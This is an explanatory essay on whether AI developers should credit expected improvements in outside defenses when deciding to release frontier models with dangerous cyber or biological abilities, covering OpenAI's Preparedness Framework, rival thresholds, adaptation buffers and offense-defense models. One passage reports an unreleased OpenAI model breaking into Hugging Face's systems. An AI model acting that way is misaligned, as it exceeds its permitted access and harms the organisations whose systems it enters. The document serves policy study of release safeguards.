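# Defender head starts and counting future defenses when deciding to release an AI model

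## What a release threshold is and what it means to count future defenses

A release threshold is the level of estimated risk below which an AI developer will make a model widely available. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, need such a limit because the same skill often helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software helps maintainers repair them and criminals break in. How much damage the criminals do depends partly on the model and partly on defenses, such as how fast companies install patches and how well hospitals back up their records. A developer that expects these defenses to improve has to decide whether to count the improvement when it judges the danger of releasing the model now.

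Future hardening is improvement in defenses outside the model that comes after the release decision. A developer gives credit for a defense when it lowers its risk estimate or raises a threshold because of that defense. The developer can also give selected defenders the model before everyone else. The defenders' head start is the time between when they get a capability and when attackers get an equivalent one. Such plans use what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available.

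### From a test to a release decision

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or restrict a model. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model can do. A release threshold is a risk threshold that governs wide availability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit addresses what people care about, but AI risk estimates are still unreliable. Koessler and his colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

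Testing starts from a threat model, a description of who might use the system to do harm and how. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that testers identify which ability makes the critical difference to such an attacker, then set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. They want experts to agree on the level before testing begins, because a dispute after the results are known does far more harm.

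OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI chooses in advance which test scores will count as warning signs, then runs automated tests on each model the framework covers. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software they can find. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results in a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human intervention.

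OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the High threshold, but it first needs a Safeguards Report. The report identifies a safeguard for each way severe harm could occur, gives evidence that the safeguard works, and assesses the remaining risk. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

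At that last step, the committee asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is OpenAI's release threshold, and it is not numerical. Other industries are more exact. Koessler and colleagues report that under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

OpenAI took its model Astra through part of this process in public. On 7 August, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for that level, and had said it would halt further development of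 such a model until it had. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to employee use and another before it reached outside users. The company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

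*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar path. It builds towards a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Below the capability threshold, the developer can make the short argument that the model is unable to help anyone do severe harm, but above it the developer has to show that its countermeasures are enough.

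### Hosted access and open weights

The countermeasures a developer can use depend on how it releases the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests, so the provider can watch for misuse, close accounts, admit only vetted customers, or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run or modify them on their own machines. Shah and colleagues point out that people who hold the weights can easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a further, comparatively small round of training. The provider also can't monitor these users, because their requests don't pass through its servers. OpenAI therefore lists the release of weights among the changes that can mean its earlier reports on a model no longer apply.

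A model released to a limited group can also end up openly available. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

When a developer counts on future hardening, the form of release determines what it can do if the forecast is wrong. Suppose it releases a model expecting power companies to repair their control systems by spring, and they do not. It can restrict access again if it hosts the model, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Even with a hosted model, it cannot undo attacks that have already taken place.

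### What exists, what has a date and what people hope for

Defenses outside the model differ in how far along they are on the day of the decision. Some already work. For example, a hospital may run an intrusion detector that catches the attacks a new model writes, and a tester can confirm this by trying them. Other defenses are funded and scheduled. A regulator may have paid for a better detector that hospitals must install by June. The tester may be able to try the detector, but somebody still has to estimate whether the hospitals will install it on time and configure it properly. Other defenses are only hopes, with no product to test and no deadline, such as a general expectation that software companies will use AI to clean up their old code.

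Counting a defense that already works is ordinary risk assessment. The dispute is over defenses that are scheduled or only hoped for, and in practice the three categories are hard to separate. Shah and colleagues list several ways to use AI for what they call societal readiness. Their list includes Google's SynthID watermark for AI-generated content, which exists, and "community notes for the entire internet", which does not yet exist. It also includes work with power utilities to patch their vulnerabilities, which could be working, scheduled or hoped for, depending on the utility.

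### Two places where credit can enter

An AI developer can define a dangerous capability as the ability to defeat a particular defense. Gekker and colleagues imagine an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system's deployment, and who worries that software developers working inside critical infrastructure might turn against it. They suggest a threshold of code that spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. The official can tailor this test to security products that meet the required standard and "are currently deployed or will be deployed next year". This wording also counts defenses that are only scheduled. If the tester uses next year's products, a model that defeats only today's will stay below the threshold. The AI developer then has no reason to add safeguards, although attackers could use the model for months before the new products arrive.

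OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" also makes a definition depend on defenses, but it doesn't specify a date. If ordinary targets become harder to attack, a model that meets the definition today might not meet it in two years, even though the model is unchanged.

A developer can also count future defenses later, when it has accepted that the model is dangerous and is judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A scheduled defense is then listed as one more reason an attack would fail, alongside the provider's own monitoring and access rules. Counting it at this stage makes it easier to check, because someone has to write down which defense they mean, when it will arrive and how much risk they subtract for it. A reviewer can then strike out the entry without redefining what counts as dangerous.

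A developer can do both. Shah and colleagues expect capability thresholds to change as society's infrastructure adapts to AI, and they also count societal readiness among the mitigations that support a safety case. Each makes sense by itself, but a developer that raises its threshold because hospitals now patch software faster, and then lowers its estimate of residual risk for the same reason, has counted one defense twice.

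There is a good reason to give future defenses some credit. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because the harm may never occur, for example if society is "ramping up its defenses". But they also warn that risk thresholds create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Forecasts of better defenses make this easy, since nobody can check them on the day of the decision.

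### Expected harm as a sum over time

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system's availability to the damage it causes into three steps: use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff (use), gains access to sensitive files (initial harm), and sells the files to a foreign state (impact). Society can intervene before each step. It can make the attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping staff contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training the staff. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, perhaps by planting false documents among the real ones.

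These steps correspond to the terms of a simple formula. Divide the future into months, and let *t* stand for a month:

Expected harm = sum over all months *t* of *A*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*)

*A*(*t*) is the number of attempted attacks in month *t*, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds against that month's defenses, and *L*(*t*) is the average damage from a successful attack. The sum runs from the date of release to some horizon, such as two years. To measure the effect of the release, the developer should include only harm beyond what would have occurred anyway, which Gekker and colleagues call marginal risk. If attackers already have a substitute, such as a rival model with the same ability, the marginal risk may be small.

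A judgment based on the release date alone takes that day's values of *A*, *p* and *L* and multiplies their product by the number of months. It matches the full sum only if nothing changes or the changes cancel out. When defenses improve, *p* falls and the release-date figure is too high. The figure can also be too low, because attackers learn to get more out of a model they already have. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may later prove able to do. Shah and colleagues cite work that raised scores on a benchmark of cyber ability by up to twenty times by giving models tools and letting them reason in steps. A developer that counts future hardening should therefore count attackers' progress too, because leaving it out biases the forecast toward release.

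### An invented example

Suppose that a model, once widely available, would cause 100 units of harm a year against today's defenses. After 12 months, hardening will cut this to 50 units a year. The developer looks two years ahead. These figures are invented.

| Choice | Harm in year 1 | Harm in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no credit for hardening | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Release now, with credit | 100 | 50 | 150 |
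| Release after one year | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the developer's release threshold is 160 over the two years, credit changes the decision by lowering the estimated harm from 200, which fails, to 150, which passes. A developer that wanted to release could stop the calculation there. But under the same forecast, waiting for the hardening lowers the harm to 50 (last row), so expected hardening can support waiting as well as releasing.

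Part of the gain from waiting comes from the choice of horizon, since a later release leaves only one year of harm to count. Suppose the developer instead counts two years of wide use from whichever release date it picks. With credit for future defenses, the harm is still 150 for immediate release but is now 100 for release after a year. Without credit, the harm is 200 either way, so on this way of counting, the hardening of defenses is the only reason to delay.

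The figure of 50 assumes that companies will harden their systems even if the model isn't released, and that closed use by the developer's staff or selected defenders does no harm in the meantime. If companies repair their systems only once a dangerous model is on the market, a year of waiting may leave those systems no more secure, and the harm in the second year would be 100. If thieves took the model after six months and used it as they could have after a wide release, the harm in the first year would be 50 instead of zero.

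The credit also assumes that the hardening is certain. If it instead has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and otherwise does not arrive within the two years, immediate release costs 160 and waiting costs 60. With a 20% chance, the costs are 190 and 90. A scheduled defense would be given a higher probability than one that is only hoped for. A developer that waits also learns whether the hardening has arrived before it has to decide on release.

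The example leaves out the benefits lost by waiting, which can be large. Bernardi and colleagues note that restricting a model's knowledge of virology might hinder bioterrorists, but also students and the scientists who fight disease. Koessler and colleagues leave benefits out of the risk estimate and consider them when asking how much risk is acceptable. In the table's terms, waiting avoids 100 units of harm but gives up one year of wide use, so the developer should release now if that year is worth more than 100 units.

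## Arguments for and against counting defenses that do not yet exist

People usually respond to new dangers, so an estimate based only on release-day defenses tends to overstate lasting harm. But a developer can justify lowering its risk estimate for this reason only if it has grounds to believe that defenders such as hospitals and power companies will be ready for a capability on time, not just that they ought to prepare for it.

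### How societies adapt

Bernardi and colleagues call this response "adaptation." They divide society's interventions into avoidance, which comes before the harmful use, defense, which comes before the initial harm, and remedy, which comes before the impact that follows. To counter terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, states could agree to track and prosecute them (avoidance), grid operators could use AI to find and patch flaws (defense), and hospitals could install backup power (remedy). Backup power helps regardless of what caused the outage, so a developer can count it without predicting how attackers will use a particular model.

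The history of road deaths gives this argument some support. Deaths rose as cars spread during the twentieth century, but according to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, they began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped. A forecast that multiplied the 1960s death rate per car by the number of cars expected in 2000 would have been far too high.

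The same history shows that adaptation can be slow. A forecaster who predicted safer roads in 1930 would have waited some forty years for road deaths to start falling. Bernardi and colleagues add that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. People can sometimes adapt before the harm arrives. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can implement solutions, and that some damage may be permanent. They recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually, to give society more time to adapt.

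Their argument therefore supports preparation and a slower release. It only weakly supports counting defenses that do not yet exist, because it gives a reason to expect less harm eventually, whereas a developer looking two years ahead needs to know what will change in that time.

### Why a fixed capability spreads

A second argument for relying on adaptation is that restriction can't last. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, which need the largest computing clusters, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed capability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster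 can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

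Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer instead. While only a few companies have a capability, everyone else can learn what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security. Software companies could build the best available models into defensive products before attackers have equivalents. Health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, which needs no AI. To gain time for this work, Toner suggests that companies delay wide availability and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that the work starts sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

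A developer might take Toner's argument as a reason to expect its own release to add less harm in later years, since attackers would have a cheap substitute by then anyway. That correction is legitimate, but it accounts only for substitutes and would be just as large if nobody had hardened any systems. Toner argues that people should urgently build defenses during the buffer, which is different from predicting that they will.

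### The case for preventing the spread

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They begin with a rule for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. If a technology favors defenders, it should spread widely. If it favors attackers but the harm stays local, whether it should spread is debatable. If it favors attackers and the harm can grow into a catastrophe, governments should limit its spread.

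They place AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure in this last group. A pathogen copies itself while scientists work on a cure, and many viruses still have none. Infrastructure software stays unrepaired for years or even decades, a problem they call patch lag. Some plants can't shut down to install a patch, some software comes from companies that no longer exist, and some equipment works only with old programs. Frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is much better protected. Repairs after an attack can also be slow. An attacker who made digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

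Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three kinds of control to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would secure model weights against theft by such groups, and providers would build safeguards into the models they host. They accept that keeping out the most capable states is implausible. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Under their plan, providers could still give selected defenders, such as verified virologists and other researchers, capabilities that ordinary users don't get.

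This position is strongest when its proponents can identify why a particular defender will be late. A developer that expects water utilities to patch their systems within a year has to explain how they will do it without interrupting the water supply, and saying that defenders will adapt is not enough. The position is weaker as a forecast for the whole field. Hendrycks and colleagues cite America's failed Cold War plans to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, but software has a finite number of flaws, whereas an attacker can keep building missiles, and a single patch can protect millions of machines.

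### Toner's objection and the replies to it

Toner objects that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny terrorists a fixed capability indefinitely, using controls that work only at the frontier. Tracking advanced chips does little once an ordinary computer is enough to provide that capability. She supports some of the same controls for other purposes, such as limiting how many countries can build the largest computing clusters.

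In a footnote, Toner responds to the objection that the frontier still matters because defenders with a newer model can beat attackers with an older one. For example, GPT-6-level defense could stop GPT-5-level hacking. She agrees that this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of using the buffer. It can't be the whole answer because patches take time to install. A better model may find a flaw in a power plant sooner, but the operator still has to schedule a shutdown to fix it.

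Toner also finds that many people who say they favor nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two, better protection against theft, and time for defenders to prepare. She disagrees with them mostly about wording. Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is substantive, because she reads them as explicitly wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely.

The slow defenses that Hendrycks and colleagues describe are the most serious difficulty for Toner's argument. If a buffer lasts two years and an industry needs ten to replace its old software, most of the work will remain when the buffer ends. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent attacks that cause huge damage. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She still thinks that making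 the most of the buffers is better than clamping down on access.

Toner compares strategies, but a release threshold requires an absolute estimate of risk. Adaptation could be the best strategy available and still leave more risk than a developer is willing to accept. A developer can therefore agree fully with Toner about strategy and give no credit for defenses that do not yet exist.

### Which weaknesses defenders can fix

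Debates about releasing AI often borrow from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether this reasoning holds for AI research. Publication helps defenders more when an adequate defense is possible, and helps attackers less when they would have discovered the knowledge anyway. An adequate defense is often possible in software, because a maintainer can write one patch and send it to every user. No such patch exists for people's willingness to believe a convincing fake, for a pathogen, or for a flaw in hardware that customers already own.

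A developer can sort the defenses it hopes to count by whether anyone has a working way to deliver them. Repairs to a maintained browser that are expected next month can deserve credit, since the browser's makers already have a way to distribute them. The hope that voters will learn to recognize faked videos deserves much less credit.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Even for software, giving everyone better tools may help attackers first. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. An attacker puts in effort *A* and a defender effort *D*, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, which security researchers call zero days. Their expected number is:

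Zero days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |

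When both sides make little effort, they tend to find different flaws, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. As effort keeps rising, the defender finds most of the flaws, and the attacker's advantage shrinks to nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The last two rows show how much a head start could help the defender. The same two amounts of effort leave 0.4 zero days if the defender makes the larger effort and 6.4 if the attacker does.

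The model supports counting future defenses only if nobody adds new flaws during the period and a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is patched. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. They call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. Automated tools may help the defender by finding the same flaws for both sides more often than human experts do.

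Some contests may never turn in the defender's favor. In a model of missile defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, some share of the missiles always gets through. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles survive on average. That is 2.5 missiles out of 10 but 25 out of 100, so growth on both sides makes the ship's position worse. The ship could avoid this only by filling the air around it so densely that no path remained open, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible. They leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to later work, so a developer can't assume that biological defenses will follow the software pattern.

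For a release decision, whether risk rises or falls within the forecast period matters more than which side eventually wins. If a new model moves both attackers and defenders from an effort of 2 to 5, the expected number of zero days rises from 1.6 to 2.5. A developer that lowered its risk estimate because defenders will eventually win would be doing so while the risk was growing.

### Attack methods also improve after release

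Attackers can get more out of an unchanged model by using better tools or by combining it with other resources. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes "asset gains", as when someone combines a model with sensitive biological data. Safeguards tested on the model alone would miss this danger. Defenders can respond further along the supply chain by having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use companies that do so, but that rule alone doesn't bind private buyers.

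Attackers can also learn from the defense. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that if attackers have a program that detects faked content, they can train against it until their fakes pass. Toner worries that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If a model's weights are open, the technique could work on every existing copy.

Suppose that defenders halve the chance that an attack succeeds, while better attack methods double it over the same period. The two changes cancel out, but a developer that counts only the defenders' work will report half the actual risk. A developer that tries to forecast both is still likely to underestimate the risk, because planned defenses have budgets and delivery dates, and there is no such information about future attack techniques.

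### Who builds the defenses and who makes the forecast

A developer has better grounds for counting defensive work it does itself than work it hopes others will do. It can offer a utility its model, its engineers and money, but it can't approve the utility's budget or decide when a plant shuts down for repairs. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) attributes somewhat more influence to developers than this suggests. The paper describes companies that deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a source of new vulnerability, but also argues that these companies can design their products so that other people respond better to failures.

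There is little evidence about the other defenses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". An untested defense may still work, but a developer that counts it at full value is assuming so without evidence.

The developer also earns more from an early release, which gives it a reason to believe optimistic forecasts. Koessler and colleagues saw the same temptation with risk thresholds in general. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the release of open weights should depend on credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, not on commercial pressure. Future defenses may still be worth counting, but the company hoping to release the model is poorly placed to forecast them. One way to judge how far to trust its forecasts is to check how earlier promises, such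 as those about deepfake detectors, turned out.

A promised defense may also do harm by making a delay seem unnecessary. If hospitals are due to get a better detector in June, that is a reason to delay a model release planned for March, but the developer may treat it as a reason to go ahead. Hospitals might put off other precautions because they expect the detector to protect them. This argument rests on how people tend to behave under pressure, and it has less support than the argument from patch lag. Still, it gives a developer good reason to ask what would happen if the promised defense came six months late.

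### Putting resilience into the threshold

Two proposals come closer to crediting defenses in the risk threshold itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four factors for a developer to consider together before publishing a model's weights. The model's capabilities, the likely attackers and the environment in which people will use the model determine how much risk the release creates. Society's resilience determines how much of that risk it can safely absorb, so a more resilient society would justify a higher threshold.

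The framework adds that open release can itself increase resilience, since defenders everywhere can run the model and build tools with it. This benefit is real but a poor basis for credit, because the weights reach attackers on the same day and defenders need time to turn them into protection. A developer that counts this expected resilience is also using the release as part of its own justification.

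The other proposal, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), would measure how prepared individual countries are. A developer might treat a model with some offensive ability as a lower priority in countries already resilient to cyberattacks, and make it refuse more requests in countries with low resilience. Only a provider of hosted access could vary its safeguards by country, because published weights reach well-defended and poorly defended countries alike, and an attacker in one can strike the other.

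Both proposals work best with resilience that an assessor can measure now. A developer that expects defenses to improve can measure them again once they have, and raise its threshold then. Counting the improvement in advance only lets it raise the threshold months earlier. An earlier release may be valuable, particularly if the model would help doctors or scientists, so the case for counting future defenses depends on whether that benefit is worth the risk that the forecast is wrong.

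## How current thresholds treat defenses outside the model

A developer that wanted its risk threshold to rise with society's resilience would need a place in its rules to record how well society is defended. OpenAI's framework doesn't have one. OpenAI neither requires nor forbids its staff to count the defenses of hospitals, power companies and software makers when they judge a model. Those defenses can still affect the judgment, mostly through the wording of the thresholds, without anyone having to record how much they count.

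### What OpenAI's committee considers

OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's capability, the threat model, the safeguards in place, and the risk that other developers' models already create. The list does not include better defenses outside the model. The group could account for them through the threat model, which it approves, but no rule requires it to.

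OpenAI's examples of safeguards against malicious users are all controls it runs itself. They support claims that the model will refuse to help, that monitors will catch misuse before it does too much harm, or that the people given access will not misuse the model. A claim that hospitals would block the attack fits none of these. OpenAI calls the examples illustrative, so its staff could add such a claim, but they would need a way to measure how well the hospitals' defenses work and a level those defenses must reach, because OpenAI asks for both with every safeguard.

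OpenAI's staff can list safeguards that do not exist yet, but a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards in place before the company deploys it. If OpenAI treated outside defenses the same way, it could list a hospital detector three months before its planned June launch, but could not rely on it until the hospitals were running it.

OpenAI has a procedure for one kind of outside change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. OpenAI has no matching procedure for improvements in outside defenses, such as a hospital's, so these can lower its requirements only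 through somebody's informal judgment.

Defenses can have a larger effect earlier, when OpenAI decides which dangers to track. A tracked danger must cause severe harm that people feel immediately, or that is inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate". If scientists found a treatment that could stop a slow-acting harm, OpenAI might stop tracking that danger and would then no longer test every covered model for it. The word "feasible" also leaves unclear whether the treatment must already exist or only be possible to make.

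OpenAI also commits to helping outside defenders. Its listed safeguards include contributing to better defensive tools and policies at the High level for cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology. OpenAI does not specify how much this work would reduce a model's estimated risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the committee's members and can decide without them, although the board of directors can reverse the decision. The person who would approve credit for outside defenses is therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success.

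### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave two reasons for revising the framework: evidence that Astra might be a Critical model, and an incident in which another of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The new approach relies on monitoring models, aligning them with what people intend, and limiting what they can reach, which are again controls within OpenAI. The old levels stayed in use that autumn. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI rated its new security model Critical, up from High for the previous one.

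One rule from that month explicitly depends on defenses outside the company. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and cites the current "security of internet infrastructure" as one reason, along with the state of alignment research and monitoring. The rule is strict because that security is weak today. OpenAI could reconsider the rule once internet infrastructure became more secure, without having to forecast the improvement.

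OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published in May 2026 for regulators and covers California's AI transparency law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It separates the analysis of a risk from the decision to accept it, and includes risk tiers for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, OpenAI does not track persuasion, because it does not think the danger meets that framework's criteria. It also believes that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so the older document's definitions continue to matter.

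### How the Critical definition can move

Under OpenAI's definition, a model has Critical cyber capability if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ...". A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many", or what a company must do to harden its systems.

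In a hypothetical case, testers try a model on 20 hardened systems and it builds working exploits for 12. A year later, after the makers have repaired their software, the same model succeeds against only three. The committee might decide that three is few enough to move the model down to High. OpenAI would then have lowered the model's classification because of the repairs without ever recording them as a reduction in risk.

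The lower rating might be fair to the owners of those 20 systems, because the model has become less dangerous to them. But a hospital running ten-year-old software was never in the sample, since its systems are not hardened. It would be as exposed as before, and OpenAI would require weaker safeguards for the model.

The threshold can also move in the opposite direction and become easier to reach. If testers take "hardened" to mean a fixed standard, such as prompt patching and constant monitoring, more systems will meet it every year. A model that can defeat that standard will then be able to defeat a growing number of hardened systems, and could reach "many" without improving.

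Software can be called "hardened" at very different levels of security, as Firefox shows. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, says the browser was one of the world's most hardened pieces of software at the start of the year. Several generations of AI models then helped harden it further, and OpenAI's researchers still found 81 unknown high-severity flaws with GPT-6 Cyber. The January and November versions were both hardened in any ordinary sense, but a model might well break into one but not the other.

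Whether a flaw is a "zero-day" also depends on defenders, because it stops being one when they learn of it. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Read literally, this half of the definition no longer covers exploits for those 588 once Linux's maintainers know about the flaws. Attackers can still use the exploits against any machine whose owner has not installed the patch, so the danger may last for months after a flaw is discovered.

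OpenAI summarized the threshold more loosely when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It wrote of "many well-protected systems" and left out the requirement that they be critical, probably to simplify for the public. The omission matters because the owners of a carefully maintained browser will harden it at a very different speed from the owners of a power station's control system.

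Setting a fixed baseline date would solve most of this problem. OpenAI already uses one on the attackers' side of its biology threshold, where it measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not shift as newer tools spread. OpenAI could likewise choose a set of software versions from a given year and keep testing models against them. If real systems then became safer, the committee would have to record the improvement separately, as a reason to accept more risk.

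Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that they expected capability thresholds to change as infrastructure adapts. When a company changes the wording of a published threshold, outsiders can compare the two versions and ask what justified the change, which they can't do if only the targets have changed. The paper most naturally describes thresholds that change after infrastructure has adapted, which would not justify raising a threshold because of a defense that is not yet in place.

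A proposal from OpenAI's leaders also has a moving reference point. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which could let AI become more capable as people do. The proposal is not in force, and it raises the same question of whether people must have gained the ability before the limit rises.

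### Thresholds that refer to harm

Other companies refer to defenses less directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm falls when defenses improve, so the same model could be above or below this threshold depending on how strong defenses are. The wording sets no date for those defenses, so an assessor could reach different answers by using today's or next year's.

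Because the comparison is with a world without generative AI, an assessor has to decide whether to count only what attackers gain from AI or to subtract what defenders gain from it.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic has no cyber threshold that outside defenses could affect. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, version 3.2 calls for the developer to argue convincingly that its model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes that argument in the system card, the report it publishes on a model's tests. Good screening by companies that sell DNA makes a catastrophe less likely, so Anthropic could cite it there. A reader would then need to check whether the screening already works or is only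 planned.

### An estimate that leaves out defensive AI

Anterola and colleagues also estimate, in dollars, the extra cyber harm per year if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a public API, which is hosted access open to ordinary customers. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the average damage, then subtract the result for a world without AI. The total is $67.9 billion a year, on top of about $500 billion of cyber harm that would occur anyway.

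They call this gross harm because the estimate leaves out the help AI gives defenders, for instance in finding flaws, patching them and detecting intruders. The estimate does account for ordinary defenses, since the $500 billion reflects what attacks cost despite them.

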